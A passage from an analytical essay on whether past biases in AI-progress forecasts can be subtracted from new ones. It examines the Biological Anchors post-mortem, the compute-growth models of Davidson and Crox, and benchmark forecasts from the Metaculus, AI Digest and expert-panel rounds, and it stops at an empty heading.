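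Some of the disagreement came from the wording of the questions, which a forecaster could not have learned from the two medians, 2050 and 2090, alone. The superforecasters had predicted the retail price of chips, whereas Cotra allowed for the discounts that big companies get, which she put at a factor of two or three. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, predicting a halving every 1.6 years, but the tournament had asked them only about image recognition.

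### What went wrong with the forecast

By 2026, 2050 looked much too late to many of the people who follow these forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) is a post-mortem of the report. It draws on a report card that John Crox published in 2025 on a later model by Tom Davidson, using data from Epoch that earlier forecasters didn't have. Most of Crox's criticisms apply to Cotra's forecast as well. Here are Cotra's assumptions as yearly multiples, next to the later estimates:

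| Component | Cotra's assumption | Yearly multiple | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, after 2025 | Doubles every 2 years | 1.41 | included in the 3.6 |
| Computing power per dollar | Price halves every 2.5 years | 1.32 | included in the 3.6 |
| Length of training run | No separate factor | 1.00 | included in the 3.6 |
| Physical compute | Product of the above | 1.87 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | Requirement halves every 2 to 3 years | about 1.3 | 3.0 |
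| Effective compute | Product of the two above | about 2.4 | 10.7 |

Astral Codex Ten considers the forecasts of spending and price pretty close and puts most of the blame on algorithmic progress, which was about 200% a year where Cotra and Davidson had assumed 30%. (It gives 3.6 as the yearly growth in effective compute that the two of them expected, but 3.6 is the later estimate for physical compute alone.)

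The post-mortem puts the distance to be covered at about twelve orders of magnitude, a trillionfold gain in effective compute. At a constant yearly multiple, the time required is the logarithm of a trillion divided by the logarithm of the multiple. With physical compute growing 3.6 times a year, a trillionfold gain takes 18 years if algorithms improve 1.3 times a year and 12 years if they improve 3.0 times. Adding Cotra's own rate for physical compute gives four cases:

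| | Algorithms improve 1.3 times a year | Algorithms improve 3.0 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute grows 1.87 times a year | 31 years | 16 years |
| Physical compute grows 3.6 times a year | 18 years | 12 years |

With 2020 as the starting year, Cotra's assumptions give 2051 and the later estimates give about 2032. The first date is very close to her published median, but partly by luck, because her full model also included a spending boom before 2025 and later ceilings on spending and hardware.

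The table also suggests that algorithmic progress was only part of the problem. Correcting it alone saves 15 years, and correcting physical compute alone saves 13. On a log scale, algorithms account for 56% of the shortfall in growth and physical compute for 44%. Run length can't explain all of the physical part, because it would have had to nearly double every year, and at that pace a three-month run would grow to about two years after three doublings. So Cotra's rates for spending or price were probably too low as well. The comparison is a little unfair to her, because her 1.41 applies only after 2025, while the later estimates draw partly on earlier years, when she expected spending to rise much faster.

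The algorithmic error had two parts. Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 1.7 times a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on a narrow test like AlexNet's, but not on a model that didn't exist yet. She also thought such a model might need progress on several separate problems, such as vision and language.

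If she had used the paper's rate unchanged, with her own rate for physical compute, the trillionfold gain would have taken 24 years instead of 31, so her adjustment added seven years. The other eight years of the difference, between 24 and 16, came from the paper's test, which was matching AlexNet. As Astral Codex Ten explains, later research found that measured algorithmic progress differs by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet was an easy one.

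This diagnosis is unusually clear, and part of it was available early. Cotra had written that algorithmic progress was the component she had spent the least time on, and added, "I expect many readers will want to change my assumptions here". In February 2022, *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* noted how little time had gone into prices, algorithms and spending compared with the brain estimates. In December 2022, Epoch published an estimate that better algorithms halved the required computation every 0.75 years, cutting it by a factor of 2.5 each year. Putting that rate into the arithmetic above, and changing nothing else, would have cut the wait from 31 years to 18. There was no error to subtract at that point, because no AI forecast for 2050 had come due.

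### Objections to the method

The same history also supports scepticism about repair. A blogger known as Nostalgebraist argued that a model as apparently complicated as Cotra's could depend on just one or two numbers, and that many of her inputs were little more than guesses. He was thinking mainly of Moore's Law, the long-running trend toward cheaper computation, and mentioned algorithmic progress almost as an aside. According to Hadshar, Cotra herself considered her price forecast the least robust. So a careful critic and the model's own author both worried most about a number that held up fairly well. Repair depends on identifying the right cause of error, which is much easier six years later.

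Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra had used single values for quantities like algorithmic efficiency instead of ranges that change over time. This made the model overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median of forecasts in 2026. In the table above, raising the figure from 1.3 to 3.0 makes the forecast 15 years earlier, so even a modest chance of the higher figure would have moved a good deal of probability to earlier dates.

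Cotra's critics and defenders also argued at length about the brain estimates, which run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ operations. Astral Codex Ten argues that they mattered surprisingly little, since the high and low ones roughly cancelled out. Growth was also faster than Cotra assumed, which made errors in these estimates matter less. At her rate of 2.4 times a year, each extra factor of ten in the requirement delays the result by 2.6 years, while at 10.7 times a year the delay is one year.

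Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach. He expected a new way of building AI to make the calculation irrelevant, one that a number for algorithmic progress couldn't capture. This is the hardest objection to answer, because nobody can put an undiscovered method into a model. The post-mortem's answer is that no such break had occurred by 2026 and that progress had mostly stayed smooth and measurable. It still credits him with arguing that AI would come sooner than Cotra thought, either because deep learning would pay off quickly or because somebody would find a replacement. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, found Biological Anchors the most informative forecast available, but conceded on his blog, Cold Takes, that its many assumptions made it less reliable.

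### Davidson's model and Crox's repair

Cotra's model leaves out AI systems that speed up AI research. Tom Davidson added this effect in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). In his model, people and money produce better chips and algorithms. These raise effective compute, which raises the share of tasks that AI can do. Some of those tasks are research, so the next round of chips and algorithms arrives sooner. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Adding this feedback loop moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

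Davidson kept the assumption that algorithms improve about 30% a year, so he repaired one omission but inherited a larger error. Crox then replaced Davidson's growth rates with Epoch's. In Davidson's model, one doubling of research effort gives 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. Crox therefore set research effort to grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, because 2.4 to the power of 1.25 is 3.0, the rate Epoch had found. This ties algorithmic progress to research effort, so the model would forecast slower progress if hiring or research computing slowed down. But Crox derived the 2.4 from the 3.0, so the model's output of 3.0 is no evidence that research effort had grown that fast.

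He made a second change as well, which the post-mortem leaves out. He judged that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson's curve has about six orders of magnitude of effective compute between 1% and 100% automation, so a system that could already do 2.5% had a shorter distance to go than Davidson had assumed. Crox lowered the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³². The two changes had these effects:

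| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

After allowing for slower scenarios, Crox settled on about 2030. The post-mortem presents this as the result of putting Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, but the growth rates alone bring the forecast only to 2034. The rest of the change depends on the 2.5%. Crox thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable for that figure and admitted it was hard to ground in data. The repair therefore replaced one guess with a measurement and the other with a new guess based on newer systems.

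Repairing a model can also move the forecast date later, because someone repairing it can find a missing obstacle as easily as a missing accelerator. An offset learned from forecasts that were too low can only raise the next one. Kannegieter presented Davidson with a review containing five independent arguments for later dates than the model gave, and Davidson encouraged him to publish it. Readers can accept some of the five arguments and reject others.

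### What reasoning training adds

The forecaster's model so far covers pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. From 2024, developers got large improvements by using computation in two other ways. One was reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning that teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. The other was using more computation when the model is run, since a model that has learned to reason at length can often do better on a hard problem by working on it for longer.

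A forecaster who tracks only pretraining would miss the gains from both extra computation at the time of use and reasoning training. Extra computation at the time of use doesn't change the training run, so effective compute stays the same while test scores go up. Reasoning training does add to training computation, but the increase can be too small to notice in the total. If reasoning training takes up 1% of a run and the developer increases it tenfold, the total rises by only 9%. A model that treats all training computation alike would predict almost no improvement from that 9%, even if the added reasoning training made the system much better at mathematics.

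There is decent evidence that this happened. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, an April 2026 report by Jean-Stanislas Denain and Alexander Barry, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The report attributes the acceleration to reasoning models.

The time horizon shows how large the gap can be. With effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year and the time horizon doubling with each fourfold increase, the simple line from earlier predicts 1.71 doublings a year. More recent estimates put the doubling time at four months, or 3.00 doublings a year, which is 1.29 more than the line predicts. Pretraining alone could explain that only if effective compute grew 64-fold a year, six times Epoch's estimate, so it is more plausible that the line lacks a term.

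A repaired version could look like this:

doublings a year = 1.71 + 0.8 × *R* + 0.5 × *U*

*R* is the number of tenfold increases in reasoning training during the year, and *U* is the number of tenfold increases in computation for each answer. The values 0.8 and 0.5 are invented. If reasoning training and computation per answer both grow tenfold in a year, the total is 3.01, about the same as an offset of −1.29 would give.

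The two methods give different forecasts once conditions change. Suppose answers become so expensive that developers stop lengthening them. *U* falls to zero, and the repaired forecast drops to 2.51 doublings a year, or one every 4.8 months. The offset stays the same until a year of disappointing results lowers it. A forecaster could anticipate that developers would stop by projecting the cost of an answer. If an answer costs ten cents and the cost rises tenfold each year, it reaches $100 in three years, and a human expert would then be cheaper for many tasks.

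One acceleration isn't enough to determine both coefficients, however. Coefficients of 0.5 and 0.8 would have fitted the same year just as well as 0.8 and 0.5, but would give a different forecast once answers stopped getting longer. Researchers can measure the effect of *U* separately by running a single model with more and less time to think. To measure the effect of *R*, they would need to train several versions of the same model, which few people outside the large companies can afford.

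Reasoning training explains less of the error in Biological Anchors. Astral Codex Ten calls it a kink in a measure that Cotra wasn't using, probably too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. That is right if reasoning training was a one-off gain, because a single improvement equivalent to ten times the effective compute would bring the date forward by only about a year at the current pace. But if it permanently raised the rate of progress, that would be wrong, because a higher rate brings the date forward by more the further away the target is. For forecasts of the next year or two, leaving out reasoning training was a serious mistake in either case.

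### A forecaster who diagnosed himself

Benjamin Todd argued in a March 2025 article that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing the AI companies' hype. In October 2026 he reviewed his predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) and concluded that he had been too cautious. He had correctly expected continued gains from pretraining, reinforcement learning, computation at the time of use and the software that lets models act as agents. But of his numerical predictions for the end of 2026, about three were on track and three or four were too low. Some forecasts he made later for an expert panel also fell well short.

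He blames two mistakes. In early 2025 he had two trends to choose from, an older, slower one and a faster one that had begun in 2024. He couldn't tell whether the faster one would last, so he often put his forecasts about halfway between them.

The midpoint of the two growth rates for the time horizon, 1.71 and 3.00 doublings a year, is 2.36. Over eighteen months that gives 3.5 doublings, while the faster trend gives 4.5, so the forecast time horizon is about half of what it should have been. Whether this was a mistake is debatable. If the two trends were equally likely, the midpoint was the forecast with the smallest expected squared error, and Todd was unlucky. It became a mistake when he had enough evidence to choose the faster trend and still used the midpoint.

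His other error was not fully appreciating that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%. He had tended to treat it as equal to a rise from 10% to 12%. Someone who reasons that way sees AI systems gain two points a year on a test and expects high scores to take decades. In fact, the yearly gains in points grow until scores approach the ceiling. Scores can't keep doubling near 100%, but on the odds scale a rise from 2% to 4% corresponds to one from 10% to about 18.5%, or from 60% to about 75%.

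The two mistakes call for different repairs. Misreading the scale mostly affects low scores on new tests, and a forecaster who understands the problem can fix every such forecast at once. The forecaster has to reconsider the choice of trend each time new data arrives. An offset would have combined the two errors, making it too large for forecasts of quantities like the time horizon, where only the trend was wrong, and too small for low test scores, where both mistakes applied.

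Todd says that he had corrected both by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. This is encouraging for repair, but it is one person's account of his own record, and he knew the outcomes when he chose the explanation. By the end of 2025 everyone else could see the faster trend too, so his forecasts might have improved without any diagnosis. He may also have become generally more optimistic after being too low so often, in which case he was adding an informal offset rather than repairing his model. To distinguish these explanations, he would have needed to write down his corrections in advance and make each forecast twice, with and without them.

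## Whether the past error is stable enough to subtract

Subtracting a past error helps only if the next error goes in the same direction and is more than half as large. Since 2019, several groups have made AI forecasts that anyone can now check, which makes it possible to test whether subtracting the bias in one round would have improved the forecasts in another.

### Forecasts that came due by 2023

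In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, and 69 of its 111 questions had clear outcomes by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked where each outcome fell in the crowd's probability distribution. Taken together, the outcomes were spread roughly evenly from the bottom of the distributions to the top, as they would be if the crowd had no bias.

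When he separated the questions by subject, he found that the crowd had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Its forecasts of economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, though chance could explain that. The pooled forecasts looked unbiased because these errors cancelled out. An offset calculated from all the questions would have been close to zero and left the benchmark forecasts too low, while one calculated from the benchmarks alone would have raised the computing forecasts, which were already too high.

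Sorting questions by subject isn't always enough either. Some of the computing questions were about the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers that, as Prieto notes, mostly run simulations and do little for AI. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament erred in the opposite direction when forecasting spending on AI training runs. A single offset for all computing questions would have moved one of these two sets of forecasts in the wrong direction.

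The early record also gave no warning of what came next. In July 2021, an analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters were expecting progress to be faster than it was. Anyone who calculated an offset at that point would have left new forecasts alone or lowered them slightly. That summer, the forecasters in Steinhardt's contest were predicting the best scores on four benchmarks for June of each of the next four years. These were their first results, for June 2022:

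| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Error in points | Factor that corrects the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | −37.6 | 7.0 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | −10.4 | 1.6 |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% | −2.3 | 1.1 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising pictures altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% | +3.8 | 0.8 |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals, which should contain the outcome nine times out of ten. Averaging the four errors in log odds gives a correction that multiplies the odds by about 1.8. Without MATH, the factor falls to 1.14.

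Even the MATH error depended on chance timing, because the 50.3% result came out on the day the forecasts fell due. If it had come out a day later, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been nearly six points too high. The average factor for the four benchmarks would then have been slightly below 1, so the same forecasts would have given no reason for an upward offset.

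Poor incentives probably don't explain the miss. The contest's 60 to 70 participants shared a small prize, worth about $80 each per benchmark over four years. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score for 2026. The score AI systems reached in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

### Two crowds and one mathematics test

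In the winter of 2024–25, the online publication AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of whom it had reached through X and its newsletter. Epoch AI helped to analyse the results:

| Quantity | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; reference solutions by human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
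| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The benchmark forecasts were good. Two were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. The largest miss was on Cybench, where some respondents thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would draw attention to the danger of cyberattacks. The RE-Bench forecast may have been less accurate than it looks, because the result comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven problems, and other recent models might have scored higher.

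Many respondents also saw part of the jump they were forecasting before they answered. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench Verified score from 55% to 71.7%. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 forecasters on the leaderboard answered after the announcement. The same organisers ran another survey in January 2026, but its questions are about the end of that year.

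The median revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, and about half of that error (on a log scale) came from an outdated starting figure. The survey started from $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the three companies' true total in December was probably nearer $6.4 billion. The 3.4-fold growth in the median forecast would have given about $22 billion from that higher start, still well short of the actual $30.4 billion. Multiplying the next forecast by 1.9 would include a correction for the outdated figure even if that forecast started from current data.

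Another group did much worse over roughly the same period. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, introduced, asks 339 experts for forecasts every month. It also collects forecasts from superforecasters and members of the public. Several of its forecasts look too low:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
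| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2026 | 14% (median expert) | At least 33%, soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most of the panel) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
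| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most of the panel) | 5.7% |

The LiveCodeBench Pro and time-horizon forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute, and the rest come from Todd's review of his own and other people's predictions. The table somewhat exaggerates the bias, because a forecast of the best score at the end of 2026 can prove too low months early but can't prove too high until the year is over. Even so, the gap between 32% and 94% on FrontierMath is too large for the selection of questions to explain.

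The size of the LiveCodeBench Pro error depends on which problems one counts. The benchmark is a set of difficult programming problems, which its organisers replace from time to time. The 33% in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* is GPT-5.2's score on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. According to a reader's comment on the post, the hard set had 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. When the panel made its forecasts, the best four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. With 15 problems, each is worth almost seven percentage points, so the experts' forecast of 14% meant about two correct answers.

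Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025. That would be eight problems out of 15, so it could be a later result on the same set or a result from a different one. The 33% figure is safer to use. It still means AI reached the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030 about five years early, although a few lucky answers make a large difference on a test this small.

FrontierMath allows the most direct comparison between the two groups. AI Digest's respondents forecast 40% for the end of 2025. Todd joined the expert panel in August 2025 and forecast 32% for the end of 2026, and most of the panel expected less. The panel had more recent information and was forecasting for a year later, yet it expected a lower score. The speed of AI progress can't explain this difference, so at least some of the bias must come from the forecasters.

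The two groups had different backgrounds. AI Digest's respondents followed AI closely, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. The expert panel includes economists and policy researchers, as well as AI scientists and people from industry. Correcting the panel's LiveCodeBench Pro forecast would have required tripling the odds. The same correction would have moved the survey's FrontierMath forecast from an almost perfect 40% to 67%. Some forecasters who expected even faster progress erred in the opposite direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later revised the estimate to about 75%.

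### Applying one round's offset to the next

The rounds with benchmark scores allow a simple test. Each correction below multiplies the odds by the average factor from an earlier round:

| Source of the offset | Forecast to correct | Before | After | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH in 2022 (× 7.0) | Contest crowd's 2021 forecast for MATH in 2023 | 21% | 65% | 69.6% |
| MATH in 2022 (× 7.0) | Steinhardt's July 2022 forecast for MATH in 2023 | about 70% or more | about 94% or more | 69.6% |
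| Four benchmarks in 2022 (× 1.8) | AI Digest survey, SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 93% | 80.9% |
| Four benchmarks in 2022 (× 1.8) | AI Digest survey, Cybench | 62% | 74% | 82% |
| Four benchmarks in 2022 (× 1.8) | AI Digest survey, OSWorld | 60% | 73% | 72.6% |
| Four benchmarks in 2022 (× 1.8) | AI Digest survey, FrontierMath | 40% | 54% | 40.7% |
| Four AI Digest benchmarks (× 1.3) | Experts' LiveCodeBench Pro forecast | 14% | 18% | at least 33% |
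| Four AI Digest benchmarks (× 1.3) | Todd's FrontierMath forecast | 32% | 38% | 94% |

The offset would have worked very well on the crowd's own forecast for the following year. In 2021 the contest's forecasters predicted that AI would score 21% on MATH in June 2023, and correcting for their 2022 miss would have brought that forecast within five points of the result. These conditions are close to ideal for an offset, because the same crowd forecast the same benchmark with the same method. But by July 2022 AI had just scored 50% on MATH, so nobody then would have used a forecast of 21% for the following year.

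For the AI Digest survey, the offset made almost no difference overall. It reduced the typical miss on the four benchmarks from 12 points to 10 but raised it slightly when measured in log odds. It improved the forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld and made the one for FrontierMath worse. (RE-Bench is excluded because its scores can exceed 1, so they don't convert to odds.) A correction based only on MATH, which multiplies all the odds by seven, would have doubled the typical miss to about 25 points.

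The AI Digest survey's small bias would have been nearly useless for correcting the expert panel. Subtracting it moves the LiveCodeBench Pro forecast in the right direction, but only from 14% to 18%. Shrinkage would have made the correction even smaller, because four errors that vary this much give only a weak estimate of the true bias.

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts allow a test on one person. She came third in the AI Digest survey, and her January 2026 review of her answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence showed that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Subtracting that error would have lowered her benchmark forecasts for 2026. But by August 2026, in *hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, so lowering her forecasts would have made them worse.

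Her August verdict is uncertain. In January she named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance, so she expected five successes in all. By mid-August AI systems had clearly done two of the tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. Two more were arguable. If successes came evenly through the year, she should have expected about three by then, so the count alone doesn't show that she was too cautious. The evidence that she was too cautious is stronger in mathematics, where AI systems had proved or disproved more than a dozen open conjectures, and on METR's time horizon. She had forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, and by early March that already looked too low to her.

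On revenue her error had the opposite sign. She forecast $17 billion for 2025, and the actual figure was about $30.5 billion, or 1.8 times as much, although she suspected that the outdated starting figure partly caused the error. Applying the whole factor to her 2026 forecast of $110 billion gives $197 billion. With OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July, raising the forecast looks right, but we won't know by how much until the year-end figures are available. She therefore needed at least two offsets, and the one for benchmarks changed sign within a year.

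### Double correction

By July 2022 Steinhardt had already adjusted for the first MATH miss, and his median for 2023 was slightly too high, if anything. Multiplying his odds by seven would have corrected for the same miss twice and pushed the forecast about 25 points above the result.

The cost is easy to work out. Suppose forecasters had a bias of *b* and have removed a share *s* of it on their own. Their new bias is (1 − *s*) × *b*. If somebody then subtracts the old bias in full, what remains is

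(1 − *s*) × *b* − *b* = −*s* × *b*

If forecasters have already corrected a share *s* of their past bias *b*, subtracting all of *b* leaves an error of *s* × *b* in the opposite direction. The subtraction therefore reduces the bias only if *s* is below one half. At exactly one half, it replaces an underestimate with an equally large overestimate. The right amount to subtract is (1 − *s*) × *b*, but calculating it requires knowing *s*.

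This can be estimated from the expert panel's time-horizon question. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panellists predicted the longest time horizon at 80% success that any AI system would reach by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a starting value of 1.5 hours and median forecasts of 3.4 hours for the experts and 3.5 for the superforecasters. The experts' median implies 1.18 doublings over the 8.4 months that remained in the year, or one every 7.1 months (1.69 a year).

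That is almost exactly the seven-month doubling time METR had published in 2025, and much longer than the four months in later estimates. The median expert was forecasting as if the acceleration hadn't happened or wouldn't last. So the experts show little sign of having corrected their error, and it is reasonable to add back the earlier shortfall of 1.29 doublings a year. This raises the forecast for the end of 2026 from 3.4 hours to 6.3.

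Todd, who says he had corrected his mistakes by the end of 2025, forecast 6 hours on the same question. From 1.5 hours, that is one doubling every 4.2 months. The same offset would raise his forecast to about 11 hours:

| Forecaster | Forecast for end of 2026 | Implied doubling time | After the offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months | 6.3 hours |
| Todd | 6 hours | 4.2 months | 11.2 hours |

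The original forecasts differ by a factor of 1.8, and the offset leaves that gap unchanged. If the four-month doubling time holds, the 2026 outcome will be close to 6.4 hours, so the offset will have corrected the experts' forecast and made Todd's inaccurate. An early measurement suggests the experts' forecast was too low. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic. The rise to that level is nearly the whole increase the panel had expected by December.

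A good way to avoid correcting a forecast twice is to look at the growth rate it implies, as in this table, before deciding whether to adjust it. Past accuracy alone won't show whether a forecaster has changed their method. Todd's record from 2025 would have justified a large upward correction just when he no longer needed one. He may have already overcorrected on revenue. He forecast $225 billion for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 and now thinks that could be too high. Multiplying it by the AI Digest survey's factor of 1.9 would give about $430 billion.

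Groups correct themselves too, though usually less than individuals who have studied their own mistakes. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. An offset calculated from their 2025 answers would count some of that rise twice. But the same panellists projected the time horizon at its old pace, so forecasters may correct their general view of AI without correcting a particular forecast.

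Cotra declined to apply an offset to her forecasts about more extreme events, such as AI systems taking over nearly all AI research. In January she had given that a 10% chance in 2026. She wrote in August that she didn't think she should mechanically raise such probabilities just because easier milestones had come early. One reason was that she had chosen the milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. If so, her error on those tasks overstates her error on work that is harder to define.

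### How many separate surprises the record contains

The rounds described so far include more than a hundred questions, but as in the 2022 tournament, many of the answers depend on the same few developments, so they provide less evidence about bias than the same number of independent questions would. Epoch AI points out that scores on the AI Digest survey's five benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying level of capability.

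Statisticians can express this as an effective number of observations. Let ρ be the correlation between any two errors, or equivalently the share of their variance that comes from a common surprise. Then *n* forecasts provide as much information about the bias as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. The values of ρ below are invented:

| Forecasts | No common surprise (ρ = 0) | One-fifth shared (ρ = 0.2) | Half shared (ρ = 0.5) |
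|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 40 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

As the number of forecasts grows, the effective number approaches 1 ÷ ρ and stops there.

Mathematics provides the clearest example. The expert panel's forecasts for FrontierMath were far too low. Todd gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major unsolved mathematics problem by December 2027, and the median estimate in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although mathematicians had not yet validated the proof. One rapid improvement in mathematical ability accounts for much of all three misses, even though they came from different people and differ in size by years or decades.

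Forecasters have been surprised only two or three times, although a single surprise can affect many questions. In 2022, language models suddenly became much better at contest mathematics. From late 2024, reasoning training raised scores on many benchmarks. The mathematical results of 2026 may be a third surprise or a continuation of the second. But the Metaculus forecasts made before 2021 showed no shortfall, and Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023 were accurate. The evidence favours some upward correction for panels that follow the old trend, though it can't establish the size of that correction precisely, however many benchmarks the panels were asked about.

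Waiting for another year of results adds more information than adding questions to last year's survey, but only if progress in the new year has different causes. Forecasts for 2025 and 2026 may both depend on how quickly companies expand reasoning training. If so, the two annual rounds will look like consistent evidence of bias but will be closer to a single observation. The test of whether the bias is stable will come when that expansion slows or another development replaces it.

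### When the measuring scale changes

An offset also assumes that a doubling or a percentage point means about the same thing from one round to the next, which is doubtful for time horizons. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. He found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes.

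Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, or 3.3 doublings. Suppose a forecaster's record covers the period when systems went from 3 minutes to 30. Their time horizons would have grown quickly with only a modest improvement in ability, and she would have underestimated the growth. Subtracting that error from a forecast about longer tasks would overcorrect, unless progress in ability had sped up in the meantime.

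The measurements also change. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists a March 2026 correction of a statistical mistake that had affected its results, and warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks. If a forecaster predicts one version of a number and METR publishes another, part of the difference comes from the change in measurement, not from her error. Published figures can differ even for a single model. At 80% success, the Forecasting Research Institute put Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours, while the technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts it at 4 hours, a gap of more than a third of a doubling.

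METR introduced new tasks in November 2026 with its latest evaluations, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. AI systems were still improving exponentially on tasks where software could check the answer, but they did worse on open-ended work. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. An offset learned from the older tasks may still suit forecasts of work with a checkable answer, but there is no reason to expect the same bias in forecasts of work that depends on judgement.

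Naam argues that the direction of the error depends on what one measures. From data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work, he estimates that their AI systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The panel's forecast of 3.4 hours would be about 13 times too high compared with the OpenAI estimate. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because METR times people who are new to a task, while the companies' figures concern work that their own specialists could do much faster. METR's researchers had estimated that this could make up to a tenfold difference.

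The panel was forecasting METR's number, so Naam's figures don't turn the panel's underestimate into an overestimate. But they do matter to anyone predicting how much research AI can do at a company. If that person raises the panel's forecast because the panel has been too low on benchmarks, then uses the result to plan for real work, the correction could make the plan worse even if it is right for the benchmark.

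### Inflation surveys and weather models

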